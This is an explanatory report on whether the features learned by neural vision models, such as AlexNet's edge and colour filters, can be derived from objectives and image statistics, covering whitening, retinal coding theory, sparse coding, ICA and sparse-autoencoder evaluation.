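# Deriving the features of neural network vision models from their learning objectives

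## What it means to derive a feature basis

Neural networks that recognise images learn their visual features from examples. Deriving those features means calculating them before training, from the quantity that training minimises, the statistics of images and the architecture of the network. This seems plausible because different trained networks learn similar features in their first layers, where they repeatedly come to respond to oriented edges and colour contrasts.

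The standard picture comes from AlexNet, the network whose success in the 2012 ImageNet contest turned computer vision towards deep learning. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained it to sort 1.2 million photographs into 1,000 categories, and in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012) they printed all 96 filters of its first layer. Each filter is a coloured square 11 pixels on a side. Many show parallel light and dark stripes at a particular angle and spacing, and others show blobs of colour. The training labels were only category names and contained no information about edges.

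Two years later, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues wrote in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014) that the pattern was so common that anyone who trained a network on photographs and got something else would suspect badly chosen settings or a software bug. They noted that the same filters appear in networks with quite different objectives: classifying images, modelling the distribution of unlabelled images, and learning sparse representations. The striped filters resemble Gabor functions. A Gabor function is a wave under a bell-shaped envelope, which looks like a few parallel stripes that fade with distance from the centre.

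The learned filters resemble Gabor functions closely, but the resemblance is easy to overstate. *Emergence of Lie symmetries in functional architectures learned by CNNs* (2021) reports a mean correlation of 92.61% between 48 learned filters and their closest Gabor functions. Those 48 were the best-fitting filters in the layer, and the network had an extra filtering stage in front that kept out unoriented blobs. Different networks also don't learn exactly the same filters. *Convergent Learning* (2015) compared three networks and found that the two most active first-layer filters in one responded to flat regions of black or light blue, while none of the eight most active filters in either of the others did. A theory should therefore explain the recurring set of filter types, and one that predicted an exact list of filters would be predicting too much.

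### Patches, filters and features

A colour image is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. AlexNet's first layer reads the image in patches, which are small squares of 11 × 11 pixels. Each patch contains 363 numbers, so it is a point in a space of 363 dimensions. A filter is a list of 363 weights. The layer multiplies each number in the patch by the matching weight and adds up the results. The sum is large when the patch looks like the filter.

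A convolutional layer slides every filter across the image, four pixels at a time in AlexNet's first layer, and records each filter's responses in a grid called a feature map. A simple nonlinearity then sets negative responses to zero. The next layer takes these maps as input, much as the first layer took the pixels, so its filters respond to combinations of edges and colours. Later convolutional layers build on the layer below in the same way. AlexNet has five convolutional layers, followed by three in which every neuron takes input from the whole layer below.

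A layer's activations are the numbers it produces for a given image. AlexNet's first layer produces 96 activations at each location, which together form a point in a 96-dimensional activation space. In this report, a feature is a property of the input that the network represents, and researchers usually model it as a direction in activation space. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) writes this model for language networks as f(x) = Az(x). Here f(x) is the list of activations for input x, the columns of the matrix A are the feature directions, and z(x) records how strongly each feature is present. The same formula applies to images.

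A feature basis is the set of directions that someone chooses to describe a layer. The individual neurons are one such set, since each neuron is an axis of the space, but the formula gives them no special status. The set may also have more directions than the layer has neurons, in which case it is not a basis in the strict mathematical sense. In the first layer, before the nonlinearity, every direction corresponds to a pattern of pixels that one can draw. This is not true of later layers, which is a large part of why theory has got furthest with the first.

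### What goes into a derivation

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists four ingredients that determine what a network learns: the architecture, the data, the task (the learning objective) and the learning rule, which includes the random starting weights and settings such as the step size. Anyone can inspect all four and record every weight at every moment of training. In their view, the obstacle is complexity, because the ingredients interact nonlinearly across a huge number of dimensions.

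AlexNet shows how a design choice made to fit the hardware can shape the features. The network was too large for one graphics processor, so its designers split it across two and let the halves exchange results only at certain layers. In every run, whatever the random starting weights, the first-layer filters on one processor came out largely colourless and those on the other largely coloured. A derivation from only the objective and the statistics of photographs would not predict this separation.

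Still, the hope is that the features depend mostly on the data. Simon and colleagues observe that in many cases models seem to learn from a small set of statistics, and they pose as an open problem which statistics these are and how they enter a predictive theory. If the set is small enough to measure, one could compute the statistics from a collection of photographs and derive the features without training a network. Some earlier results are encouraging. Neuroscientists had proposed that the brain recodes its input to remove redundancy, and models in that tradition, including sparse coding, produced edge filters long before AlexNet did.

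There are also reasons to be cautious about deriving a feature basis. The theory that Simon and colleagues foresee deals mainly with coarse averages over many weights and examples, whereas a feature basis is fine-grained. They also concede that functions meaningful to people are hard to describe mathematically, and that no one can write down a formula that tells cats from dogs. The field also has no agreed formal definition of a feature, which they list as a separate open problem.

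### Principal components and rotational ambiguity

The simplest statistics of images are the correlations between pixels. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, and the covariance matrix Σ records how the values at every pair of positions in a patch vary together. The principal components are the eigenvectors of Σ, which are uncorrelated directions ordered by how much the patches vary along them.

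Suppose two pixels each have variance 1 and the correlation between them is 0.9. The principal components are then the sum and the difference of the two pixels, each divided by √2, with variances of 1.9 and 0.1, so most of the variation is in overall brightness and very little is in contrast. For full patches of natural images, the components look like waves of different spacing. Chowers and Weiss (2022) use this in *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?* to treat each component as representing a narrow band of spatial frequencies, from broad gradients to fine detail.

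Now suppose that the objective is to make a set of filter outputs uncorrelated and equal in variance, which is called whitening. In the two-pixel case one divides the sum by √1.9 and the difference by √0.1. But the job is equally well done if one then turns the two outputs through any angle, because a round cloud of points stays round when it turns. Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer (2015), in *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation*, give the general solution:

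W = Q Σ^(−1/2), for any orthogonal matrix Q.

The rows of W are the filters, and Q is a rotation (possibly with a reflection). The covariance of the outputs is WΣWᵀ = QQᵀ, which is the identity matrix for any Q. This freedom to choose Q is called rotational ambiguity. For a patch of 363 numbers, it leaves 65,703 angles free, and every choice of angles satisfies the objective exactly.

Choosing one solution requires a further criterion. Kessy and colleagues describe several, each yielding a different W from the same data. One keeps the outputs as close as possible to the original variables, and another puts as much of the variation as possible into the first few outputs. Any objective that depends only on correlations also fails to determine a single solution, so an account of edge filters needs something beyond correlations.

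Sparsity is one candidate for determining the feature basis, and in an idealised case it is sufficient. Peng and colleagues prove that if a layer's activations are exact sums of at most K features, and if all combinations of K features occur in enough variety, then no other set of the same size can describe the activations as sparsely, apart from a relabelling. Any smaller set needs at least 2K features for some input. The theorem also requires that the feature directions not overlap too much, and it assumes that an exact sparse description exists, which is uncertain for a real network. Another candidate is the nonlinearity, which acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the activations before it generally changes what the network computes.

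### How much a derivation can predict

Theories of features differ in how much they try to predict. The least demanding target is how strongly a layer responds to each frequency. Chowers and Weiss measure this with an energy profile. For each principal component, they take its dot product with every filter, square the results and average them over the filters. They found the profiles to be very stable. In VGG11, a standard image classifier, profiles from different random starts correlated at between 0.97 and 0.99, depending on the dataset. But a rotation that mixes the filters with one another leaves the profile unchanged. A bank of clean edge filters therefore has the same profile as a scrambled version of it, so a theory can predict the profile correctly without predicting that the filters detect edges.

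A derivation may also predict the subspace that the filters span, which is the set of all weighted sums of the filters. AlexNet's 96 filters span at most 96 of the 363 dimensions of a patch, and a pattern at right angles to all of them produces no response. When a layer has more filters than the patch has dimensions, as is common with 3 × 3 patches, the filters can span the whole space, so the prediction rules out little. Mixing the filters does not change the subspace.

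In the AlexNet picture, people notice that one filter is a vertical edge and another is a blue-orange contrast. Only a theory of the individual directions addresses these observations. Such a theory has to remove the rotational ambiguity by a mechanism that actually operates in training.

The features of later layers are the most demanding to derive. Yosinski and colleagues tested how early in a network the features begin to depend on the task. They divided the ImageNet categories at random into two halves of 500 and trained an eight-layer network on each. Then they copied the first few layers of one network, froze them, and trained new upper layers on the other network's categories. Accuracy barely changed when they transferred one or two layers, dropped slightly with three, and dropped more with four to seven. Task-specific features explain only part of this drop. Accuracy also fell when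 the researchers froze the first few layers of a network and retrained the layers above them on the *same* categories, if the cut came in the middle of the network. It fell most when the cut came after the fourth or fifth layer. The layers on either side of the cut had adapted to each other in ways that retraining the upper ones alone did not recover. Still, each unit in the last layer stands for one category, and the designers' choice of categories cannot be derived from the statistics of unlabelled photographs.

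### Three meanings of an ideal basis

The "ideal features" for vision may mean any of three things: features that are optimal for the objective, so that no other set scores better; features that a particular network learns; or features that people can read, each matching something a person can name. Experiments have shown that these can differ.

Chowers and Weiss trained VGG networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, with the first layer frozen at its random starting weights. In the deeper networks, performance hardly changed because the later layers compensated. So although training reliably produces the familiar first-layer filters, the objective can be met about as well without them, at least in that setting. This may not hold for larger problems, since Yosinski and colleagues found that random lower layers did worse than trained ones on ImageNet.

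Readability can similarly change without a change in performance. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) compared the 256 units in the fifth layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes against 1,197 labelled concepts, from colours and textures to objects. A unit counted as a detector for a concept if the regions where it responded most strongly overlapped enough with the regions people had labelled as that concept. Applying a random rotation to the layer reduced the number of distinct concepts with a detector by 80%.

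The rotation removed no information needed for the task, since the layers above can undo it. When the researchers retrained those layers, accuracy was 51.7% with the rotation and 51.9% without it. The neurons' own axes were thus far more readable than a random basis that served the task equally well. Some other basis could still be more readable than the neurons' axes. The count also depends on the list of concepts, because a unit that responds to something missing from the list is not counted.

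### Why a derived basis would be useful

Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what trained networks compute, have a practical reason to want such calculations. Their most popular tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sparse sum of learned directions. It always returns a set of directions, but the network's true features are unknown, so researchers can't check theLearned directions against them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, identify this as a central difficulty for work on language models. To address it, they build artificial activations from 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. None of the autoencoder designs they tested recovered the features perfectly.

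The checks researchers usually rely on when the true features are unknown are weak. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, also used artificial data, and found that three of four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features while accounting for about 71% of the variance. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct its data well with mostly wrong features. Interpretability was no better as a check, since in further tests their random baselines scored 0.87, against 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) points out that the common measure of success compares directions and ignores whether the autoencoder's unit ever activates, so even a direction that matches a real feature may play no part in the computation.

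Agreement between separate autoencoders is better evidence. Peng and colleagues trained autoencoders of increasing size on two language embedding models. About 70% of the features found by the autoencoders with roughly 4,000 units reappeared in every larger one, up to 131,072 units. But autoencoders all use the same method, so their agreement could come from errors in that method.

A basis calculated from the objective and the data would be a different kind of evidence, because it would not depend on the activations that the autoencoder is meant to explain. But it would have to be a prediction of what the network learned. A basis that is merely optimal for some encoding objective would be the wrong standard for judging the autoencoder. The early layers of vision networks are the obvious place to try this, because their inputs are patches whose statistics anyone can measure, and researchers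 have already catalogued the early neurons of one classifier, InceptionV1, by hand.

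## Features predicted from correlations between pixels

In an early account of redundancy reduction in the brain, *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*, Barlow (1961) proposed that the relays between an animal's sense organs and its brain recode incoming signals to reduce their redundancy while losing little information. Redundancy is the share of a channel's capacity that its messages leave unused, or 1 − H/C, where H is the rate at which the messages carry information and C is the highest rate the channel allows. Barlow compared this recoding to a newspaper, which doesn't report that the sun set last night because readers expect it. A relay can likewise save nerve impulses by using fewer for common inputs than for rare ones.

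Even a tiny example of such a code contains a feature detector. Suppose a relay has two input nerve fibres, A and B, and two output fibres. A and B both seldom fire, and B hardly ever fires without A. The most economical code keeps both outputs silent when both inputs are silent, and fires both outputs only when B fires without A, which is the rarest case. If the code loses no information, one of the outputs must fire exactly when only one of A and B fires. Barlow predicted that real sensory cells would similarly respond to fairly complex features of their input.

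Barlow assumed noiseless pathways and did not calculate any filters. *What Does the Retina Know About Natural Scenes?* (Atick and Redlich, 1992) turned his idea into a calculation for the retina, and *Could information theory provide an ecological theory of sensory processing?* (Atick, 1992) sets out the derivation step by step. The derivation makes the simplifying assumptions that the filters are linear and that the images are Gaussian, and therefore completely described by the correlations between their pixels. Uncorrelated Gaussian outputs are also independent, so removing the redundancy between them amounts to whitening them.

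### Why principal components look like waves

Averaged over many photographs, the covariance of two pixels depends on the displacement between them and hardly at all on where in the picture they lie. This property, translation invariance, is enough to make the principal components waves. Take a single row of pixels and write C(d) for the covariance of two pixels a distance d apart. Multiplying the covariance matrix by a wave of frequency f gives, at position x,

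Σ_y C(x − y) cos(2πfy) = S(f) cos(2πfx), where S(f) = Σ_d C(d) cos(2πfd).

Multiplying the covariance matrix by a sine wave of frequency f gives the same wave multiplied by a number, S(f). The wave is therefore an eigenvector of the matrix, and S(f) is the variance along it. The function S is the power spectrum. The borders of a real patch make this result slightly inexact, so the components only resemble sine waves.

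Each wave fills the whole patch with stripes of equal strength, so it is not local. It is also not much like an edge, because a single sharp edge contains waves of many frequencies. The derivation used only one property of photographs, translation invariance, which random textures can share, so the wave shapes contain no information about objects.

The variances depend on the content of the photographs. Atick relies on measurements by David Field, who found that the power spectrum of natural scenes falls roughly as 1/f², so stripes ten times finer have about a hundredth of the power. In this model the power depends only on the spacing of the stripes, so waves with the same spacing have the same variance at every orientation.

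### Whitening two pixels

In the earlier example of two pixels with correlation 0.9, the normalised sum and difference have variances of 1.9 and 0.1. The gains that whiten them are 1/√1.9 ≈ 0.73 and 1/√0.1 ≈ 3.16, so whitening amplifies the difference over four times as much as the sum. The table shows this solution and two others.

| Solution | One output | The other output |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaled principal components | 0.51x₁ + 0.51x₂ | 2.24x₁ − 2.24x₂ |
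| The same outputs turned by 45°, with one sign flipped | 1.94x₁ − 1.22x₂ | −1.22x₁ + 1.94x₂ |
| One pixel left as it was | x₁ | −2.06x₁ + 2.29x₂ |

In every row the outputs are uncorrelated and have variance 1, apart from rounding, but the filters are quite different. The top row has a brightness detector and a contrast detector. In the middle row, each output is one pixel minus about 0.63 of its neighbour. In the bottom row, the second output is the part of x₂ that x₁ does not predict, scaled up to variance 1.

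All three pairs have the same energy profile, with an average squared response of 0.26 to the sum and 5 to the difference. Every whitening solution satisfies WᵀW = Σ⁻¹, so the average squared response to a component is inversely proportional to that component's variance.

### Noise and the band-pass filter

The whitening gain is proportional to 1/√S(f), which for natural images rises in proportion to f. This rise can't continue to the finest visible detail, because real inputs contain noise. Suppose each of the two pixels carries independent noise of variance 0.05. Whitening gives the signal a variance of 1 in both the sum and the difference, but the noise then has variance 0.03 in the sum and 0.5 in the difference. Photon noise has a roughly flat spectrum, so a retina that whitened all frequencies would mostly amplify noise at the high ones.

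Atick therefore has the retina smooth the image first and whiten the result. The combined gain is

G(f) = c M(f) / √( M(f)² [S(f) + N²] + N₀² ).

Here f is the spatial frequency, in cycles per degree of visual angle, and S(f) is the power spectrum of natural scenes. N² is the power of the noise that arrives with the image, such as the randomness of photon counts, and N₀² is the power of the noise added later in the retina. M(f) is the smoothing filter, which combines the blur of the eye's optics with further noise suppression. The constant c sets the overall scale.

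At low frequencies S(f) is much larger than the noise, and G(f) is close to c/√S(f), which rises with f. At high frequencies M(f) is so small that N₀² dominates the denominator, and the gain is close to cM(f)/N₀, which falls with f. The filter is therefore band-pass, with a peak at an intermediate frequency. In dimmer light the noise exceeds the signal at a lower frequency, so the peak moves towards coarser detail until the filter only smooths.

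Only the rising side of this curve comes from whitening the image. The falling side depends on M, and Atick admits it is unclear what principle determines M in a real retina. He chose a filter that preserves as much information about the signal as possible for a given total output.

### How locality selects centre-surround filters

The gain specifies how strongly a filter responds to each wave, but not where the waves' crests fall, and the outputs are equally white however the crests line up. If the crests all coincide at one point, the waves reinforce each other there and largely cancel further away, producing a small round spot surrounded by a ring of opposite sign. Retinal ganglion cells, whose fibres form the optic nerve, have receptive fields of this kind. Light in the centre excites the cell and light in the surround inhibits it, or the reverse. Atick obtains this shape by requiring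 all the outputs to use the same local filter at different positions.

Another way to choose a whitening matrix is to keep the outputs as close as possible to the original pixels, a criterion from Kessy and colleagues. This gives symmetric whitening, W = Σ^(−1/2) with no further rotation. The middle row of the table shows the two-pixel case. Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge (2008), in *Natural Image Coding in V1*, point out that symmetric whitening too produces centre-surround shapes on patches of natural images, and suggest that it could reduce the wiring an eye needs.

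Whitening with a randomly drawn rotation produced filters with no regular structure except that they favoured a band of frequencies, yet it removed almost as much redundancy as symmetric whitening. On grey patches of 7 × 7 pixels, random whitening removed 3.13 bits per dimension and symmetric whitening only 0.03 bits more. The two differ only because these figures count every kind of statistical dependence, not just correlations. Reducing redundancy therefore gives almost no reason to prefer regular filters to irregular ones, and the filters' shape comes from the requirement that they be local.

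In *A Single Model Explains both Visual and Auditory Precortical Coding*, Shan, Tong and Cottrell (2016) trained a linear model to reconstruct patches of 20 × 20 pixels from 100 outputs, with a penalty on the total size of the connection weights and a cap on each output's average squared response. After training, 96% of the connections were exactly zero, yet the model still captured 99.2% of the variance that 100 principal components capture. The remaining connections formed small, overlapping blobs that tiled the patch. To measure how much of one blob an image contains, a filter has to subtract the contribution of neighboring blobs, and this subtraction gave the filters their surrounds.

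Shan and colleagues explain that the reconstruction error determines the subspace, the cap determines the lengths of the feature vectors, and the penalty on connections determines their rotation, which would otherwise be ambiguous. Sparse coding instead penalises the number of active units.

### Colour contrasts

Correlations also account for some colour features. The eye's red-sensitive and green-sensitive cones respond to overlapping ranges of wavelengths, so their signals are correlated. If the correlation is r, the sum and difference of the two signals have variances proportional to 1 + r and 1 − r, as with the two pixels. The sum measures brightness and the difference measures red-green contrast.

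Atick used this to explain why species differ. For goldfish, whose two cone types overlap little, he set r to 0.2. Both channels then carry a good signal, and the predicted cells compare red with green in both the centre and the surround, with opposite signs in the two regions. For primates, whose cone types overlap a lot, he set r to 0.85. The difference channel is then so weak that sending it separately would waste optic nerve fibres, so Atick mixed the two channels by a rotation of about 45° to give each fibre an equally good signal. The mixed filters receive red mainly in the centre and green mainly in the surround, or the other way round, as many primate cells do. The match is only qualitative, because Atick had little data on the real correlations and chose a simple form for them.

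When Shan and colleagues trained their model on colour photographs, 193 of its 256 features were black-white blobs, 48 were blue-yellow and 15 were red-green. These features look more like the coloured blobs in AlexNet's first layer than like its stripes.

### How well the theory fits the retina

The theory does best on contrast sensitivity, which measures how faint a pattern of stripes an observer can detect at each spacing. Atick found reasonable agreement between his predicted curves and measurements of human vision at several light levels. He called the prediction parameter-free, which is too generous, since he had to set several constants. But he used the same constants at every light level, so the change in the curves as the light dims does test the theory. The theory also predicts that sensitivity to coarse patterns doesn't depend on the light level, while sensitivity to fine ones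 grows with the square root of the light level, and experiments had found this transition.

He did not expect a close match to single cells, because the calculation describes the whole population of outputs. Single cells still agree qualitatively with an important prediction of the theory, that optimal coding gives no response to uniform light. *Ambitions for theory in the physics of life* (2024) notes that in many ganglion cells the centre and surround have equal weight, so their responses to uniform light cancel.

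Direct tests have given whitening less support. In *Do retinal ganglion cells project natural scenes to their principal subspace*, Abbasi-Asl, Pehlevan and colleagues (2016) analysed 152 salamander ganglion cells responding to a film of leaves and branches in the wind. The cells were less correlated than the pixels, but significant correlations remained. The result for the spectrum depended heavily on how components of the film were paired with components of the cell responses. When they were paired in order of size, the response variances fell about as steeply as the film's, with a slope of 1.09 where perfect whitening would give 0. When they were paired by how well their activity matched over time, the slope was 0.08. The researchers concluded that the retina flattens the spectrum only partly.

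*Spatial Adaptation of Primate Retinal Ganglion Cells Between Artificial and Natural Stimuli* reports that surrounds in primates grew stronger under natural stimulation, as the theory predicts, but that this did little to whiten the responses of three of the four cell types. Receptive fields may also not be the main cause of decorrelation in the retina. *Retinal Processing* cites a finding by Xaq Pitkow and Markus Meister that most of it came from nonlinear processing and a smaller part from receptive fields. Nonlinear processing can increase redundancy too. *Nonlinear receptive fields evoke redundant retinal coding of natural scenes* found strongly correlated firing in some cell types of primates and mice, especially when a shift of gaze brought a high-contrast part of the scene into view.

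Linear whitening also does little to explain why the retina has so many types of cell. Virgili and Marre (2025), in *Retinal processing of natural scenes*, cite counts of at least 32 functional types of ganglion cell in the mouse, and note that different types can become very similar when reduced to nearly linear models. Adding a penalty for nerve impulses helps explain some of the variety, such as the split between cells that respond to light and cells that respond to dark. Barlow later argued, in *Redundancy reduction revisited*, that his hypothesis had put too much emphasis on compression, although he still thought redundancy was important.

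### Why correlations do not select edges

Centre-surround filters respond equally to all orientations, but many of AlexNet's first-layer filters are striped and respond most to particular orientations. The arguments for locality in the retina also don't carry over directly to AlexNet. An eye has to limit its wiring and send its signals down a noisy optic nerve, whereas AlexNet's training objective included no penalty on the number of connections a filter used. Measurements are needed to establish whether trained classifiers whiten their inputs at all.

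Because of the rotational ambiguity, whitening permits oriented filters but does not select them. As a control, Shan and colleagues trained their model on pink noise, random images with the same kind of falling spectrum as natural scenes but no objects or edges. It learned essentially the same centre-surround filters as it had from photographs, so it did not need that structure to learn them. On white noise, in which the pixels are uncorrelated, each filter responded to a single pixel.

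Any method that uses only the covariance matrix returns the same solutions for photographs and noise if they have the same covariance. Eichhorn and colleagues note that researchers have obtained oriented filters from covariances by adding constraints such as locality or symmetry. However, the edges in the photographs affect these derivations only through the spectrum. To use the edges themselves, a theory needs statistics that differ between photographs and pink noise, such as those that independent component analysis and sparse coding use.

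## Features predicted by sparse coding

To capture edges, a theory needs statistics on how three or more pixels vary together. Olshausen and Field (1996) demonstrated this in *Natural image statistics and efficient coding* with a picture of squiggly lines. They measured the joint statistics of all pairs of pixels within an 8-pixel radius and generated a new picture with similar pairwise statistics, but the lines did not reappear. When they instead matched the joint statistics of 3 × 3 blocks, the new picture contained local, oriented structure.

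Pairwise correlations don't capture sharp edges, because an edge forms where waves of different frequencies line up at the same point, and correlations don't depend on this alignment. Olshausen and Field conjectured that natural images have a sparse structure, meaning that each image can be described with a few elements from a large set. Sparse coding turns this conjecture into a learning objective.

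### The objective and the two training steps

Sparse coding describes an image patch I as a weighted sum of elements φ₁, φ₂ and so on, each of which is a small picture the size of the patch. The set of elements is the dictionary. The weights a₁, a₂ and so on are the coefficients, which change from patch to patch while the dictionary stays the same. The objective in Olshausen and Field's *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996) is to minimise, on average over many patches,

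E = Σ_x [ I(x) − Σ_i a_i φ_i(x) ]² + λ Σ_i S(a_i/σ).

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, summed over the pixel positions x. The second is the sparsity penalty, in which S is a function such as |a| or log(1 + a²), σ is a scaling constant and λ sets the weight of the penalty. For a given sum of squares, these functions penalize one large coefficient less than several small ones. For example, log(1 + a²) sums to 1.61 for the coefficients 2 and 0, but to 2.20 for √2 and √2. Sparse autoencoders later applied the same kind of objective to the activations of trained networks.

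Training alternates between two steps. The first is inference, which keeps the dictionary fixed and finds the best coefficients for the current patch by following the gradient:

da_i/dt ∝ b_i − Σ_j C_ij a_j − (λ/2σ) S′(a_i/σ).

Here b_i is the dot product of the patch with element i, and C_ij is the dot product of elements i and j. The sum over j reduces a coefficient when overlapping elements already account for the same part of the patch, and the last term pushes the coefficient towards zero. The second step keeps the coefficients fixed and changes each element slightly:

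Δφ_i(x) ∝ ⟨ a_i [ I(x) − Î(x) ] ⟩,

where Î is the reconstructed patch and the angle brackets denote an average over patches. Each element moves towards whatever the reconstruction missed in the patches that used it. Without a further constraint the elements would grow for ever, because doubling an element and halving its coefficient leaves the reconstruction unchanged and lowers the penalty. Olshausen and Field therefore rescaled the elements during training to keep the variance of every coefficient the same.

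Neither term of the objective depends on which pixels are neighbours. Shuffling the pixels of every patch in the same way would only shuffle the pixels of the learned elements. Any locality in the elements must therefore come from the images. Olshausen and Field's tests on artificial images support this. The algorithm recovered single pixels when the images were built from a few isolated pixels, and gratings when they were built from a few gratings that filled the patch. It also recovered overlapping Gabor functions.

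### The 1996 experiment

For the main experiment, Olshausen and Field took ten 512 × 512 pixel photographs of natural scenes in the American northwest. They filtered the photographs with a gain of f·exp(−(f/f₀)⁴), where f₀ is 200 cycles per picture. Like Atick's retinal filter, this whitens the coarser detail and suppresses the finest. Without the whitening, the squared error would have given too much weight to low frequencies. They then trained a dictionary of 192 elements, starting from random values, on patches of 16 × 16 pixels. The dictionary settled after about 4,000 updates, each based on 100 patches.

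Nearly all the elements were local, oriented stripes. Each of these was band-pass, covering a limited range of spatial frequencies. Together they covered the patch at many positions, orientations and scales. A few low-frequency elements instead spread over much of the patch.

The trained dictionary also made the code sparser than the random starting dictionary did. The measure of sparsity was kurtosis, which is zero for a Gaussian distribution and large for a distribution with a sharp peak at zero and long tails. The coefficients had a kurtosis of 20 with the trained dictionary and 7 with the random one. The reconstruction error was 10% of the variance of the images.

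### How sparsity removes the rotational ambiguity

A small example shows why a sparse objective can choose between solutions that whitening treats as equal. Let s₁ and s₂ be independent sources, such as the strengths of two possible edges in a patch. Each is zero 90% of the time and is otherwise √10 or −√10 with equal probability, so each has variance 1. Now turn them through an angle θ:

u₁ = s₁ cos θ + s₂ sin θ, and u₂ = −s₁ sin θ + s₂ cos θ.

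The outputs are uncorrelated and have variance 1 at every angle. The table compares their sparsity.

| Angle | Average number of non-zero outputs | Average sum of absolute values | Average log(1 + u²) penalty | Kurtosis of each output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 7.0 |
| 30° | 0.38 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 4.4 |
| 45° | 0.37 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 3.5 |

The original sources are the sparsest on every measure. In about 95% of cases where any source is active, only one is. Its value of √10 appears in a single output at 0°, but at 45° it is spread over two outputs of size √5, whose absolute values add up to 4.47 instead of 3.16.

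At an angle θ, the kurtosis is 7(cos⁴ θ + sin⁴ θ), which is less than 7 except at multiples of 90°. Rotating by a multiple of 90° only swaps the sources or changes their signs, so sparsity determines the directions up to order and sign.

This works only because the sources are not Gaussian. If s₁ and s₂ were independent Gaussians of equal variance, u₁ and u₂ would have the same joint distribution at every angle, and no penalty could be used to distinguish the angles. The same is true of whitened Gaussian noise, so non-Gaussian structure, such as edges, must determine the directions found in photographs.

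### Independent component analysis

Another approach, independent component analysis (ICA), requires the outputs to be statistically independent, so that knowing one gives no information about the others. This is stronger than requiring them to be uncorrelated. In the example, the outputs at 45° are uncorrelated, but whenever one has size √5, so does the other.

Bell and Sejnowski (1997), in *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters*, assumed that each patch is a sum x = As of as many independent sources as there are pixels. They looked for a matrix W that recovers the sources as u = Wx. The rows of W are the filters, and the columns of its inverse, A, are the dictionary elements. Their algorithm passes each output through an S-shaped function, y = 1/(1 + e^(−u)), and adjusts W to make the joint entropy of the y values as large as possible. The entropy is highest when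 the y values fill their range evenly, which requires them to be independent. The update is

ΔW ∝ ( 1 + (1 − 2y) uᵀ ) W,

where the first 1 stands for the identity matrix.

The algorithm was trained on 17,595 patches of 12 × 12 pixels from four scenes with trees and leaves. The patches were already symmetrically whitened, so it had little left to learn except a rotation. The resulting 144 filters were local and mostly oriented. Their outputs had an average kurtosis of 10.04, compared with 3.74 for principal components and 4.5 for symmetric whitening. All three sets of filters decorrelate the same patches, so the differences in kurtosis come from the choice of rotation.

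*Learning Linear, Sparse, Factorial Codes* (Olshausen, 1996) showed that ICA and sparse coding both look for the dictionary that makes the observed patches most probable under the same model. In this model, each patch is a sum of dictionary elements weighted by coefficients, plus Gaussian noise of variance σ_N². The coefficients are independent, each with a distribution proportional to exp(−βS(a)). Up to a constant, the negative logarithm of the joint probability of a patch and its coefficients is E/(2σ_N²), with λ = 2σ_N²β (taking the scaling constant σ as 1).

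The probability of the patch alone is an integral over all possible coefficients, which is usually intractable. Olshausen and Field's algorithm uses only the most probable coefficients. Bell and Sejnowski's algorithm avoids the problem by assuming no noise and as many elements as pixels. Only one set of coefficients can then produce a given patch, and the integral becomes exact:

log p(I) = −β Σ_i S(w_i · I) + log |det W| + constant,

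where w_i is row i of W. The determinant keeps the filters from shrinking to zero, which would otherwise minimise the penalty. Rescaling the elements has a similar role in sparse coding. The two algorithms match when the slope of the S-shaped function equals the assumed distribution of the coefficients. Bell and Sejnowski's function corresponds to the penalty 2 log cosh(u/2), which grows like |u| for large outputs.

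It is less clear how much the oriented filters improve the code. Eichhorn and colleagues note that some earlier studies found that higher-order correlations in natural images were generally insignificant, while others reported that ICA removed over 100% more redundancy than decorrelation. A sparse objective can therefore produce edge filters even if they improve the code only slightly.

### What the prediction depends on

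The choice of sparsity penalty seems to have little effect on the general type of feature learned. Olshausen and Field tried three penalties, −exp(−a²), log(1 + a²) and |a|, and found qualitatively similar dictionaries. But Perrinet (2015), in *Sparse models for Computer Vision*, warns that the assumed distribution of the coefficients strongly affects the results and needs careful tuning. He also describes a penalty that counts the active coefficients, which is closer to the everyday meaning of sparsity but makes finding the best coefficients a hard combinatorial problem.

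Because λ = 2σ_N²β, assuming more noise has the same effect as raising the penalty. The reconstruction can then leave out faint structure, but if the assumed noise is low, the dictionary has to account for almost everything. Lewicki and Olshausen (1999), in *Probabilistic framework for the adaptation and comparison of image codes*, assumed noise so low that the code was precise to about 7.8 bits. Alongside the usual stripes, they obtained some faint checkerboard elements that resembled principal components, and suggested that these might describe small-amplitude noise in the photographs.

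Preprocessing can change how local the dictionary elements look. Bell and Sejnowski's filters were local, but their dictionary elements were edges that extended across the patch. Their filters also covered a narrower range of scales than Olshausen and Field's elements. When Bell and Sejnowski ran their algorithm on Olshausen's filtered photographs, the elements became local Gabor patches at several scales, much like Olshausen and Field's.

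The filters also depend on the choice of photographs. In *Independent component filters of natural images compared with simple cells* (1998), van Hateren and van der Schaaf ran ICA on many subsets of 4,212 photographs. A set mostly of waterside grass and reeds gave noticeably different filters from a set taken inside a wood, although the two sets looked similar at a glance. The pixel grid also affected some filters. ICA produced too many horizontal and vertical ones, and a smaller excess remained after the researchers rotated every patch by a random angle. The random rotation made all orientations equally common in the patches, so the remaining excess had to come from the grid.

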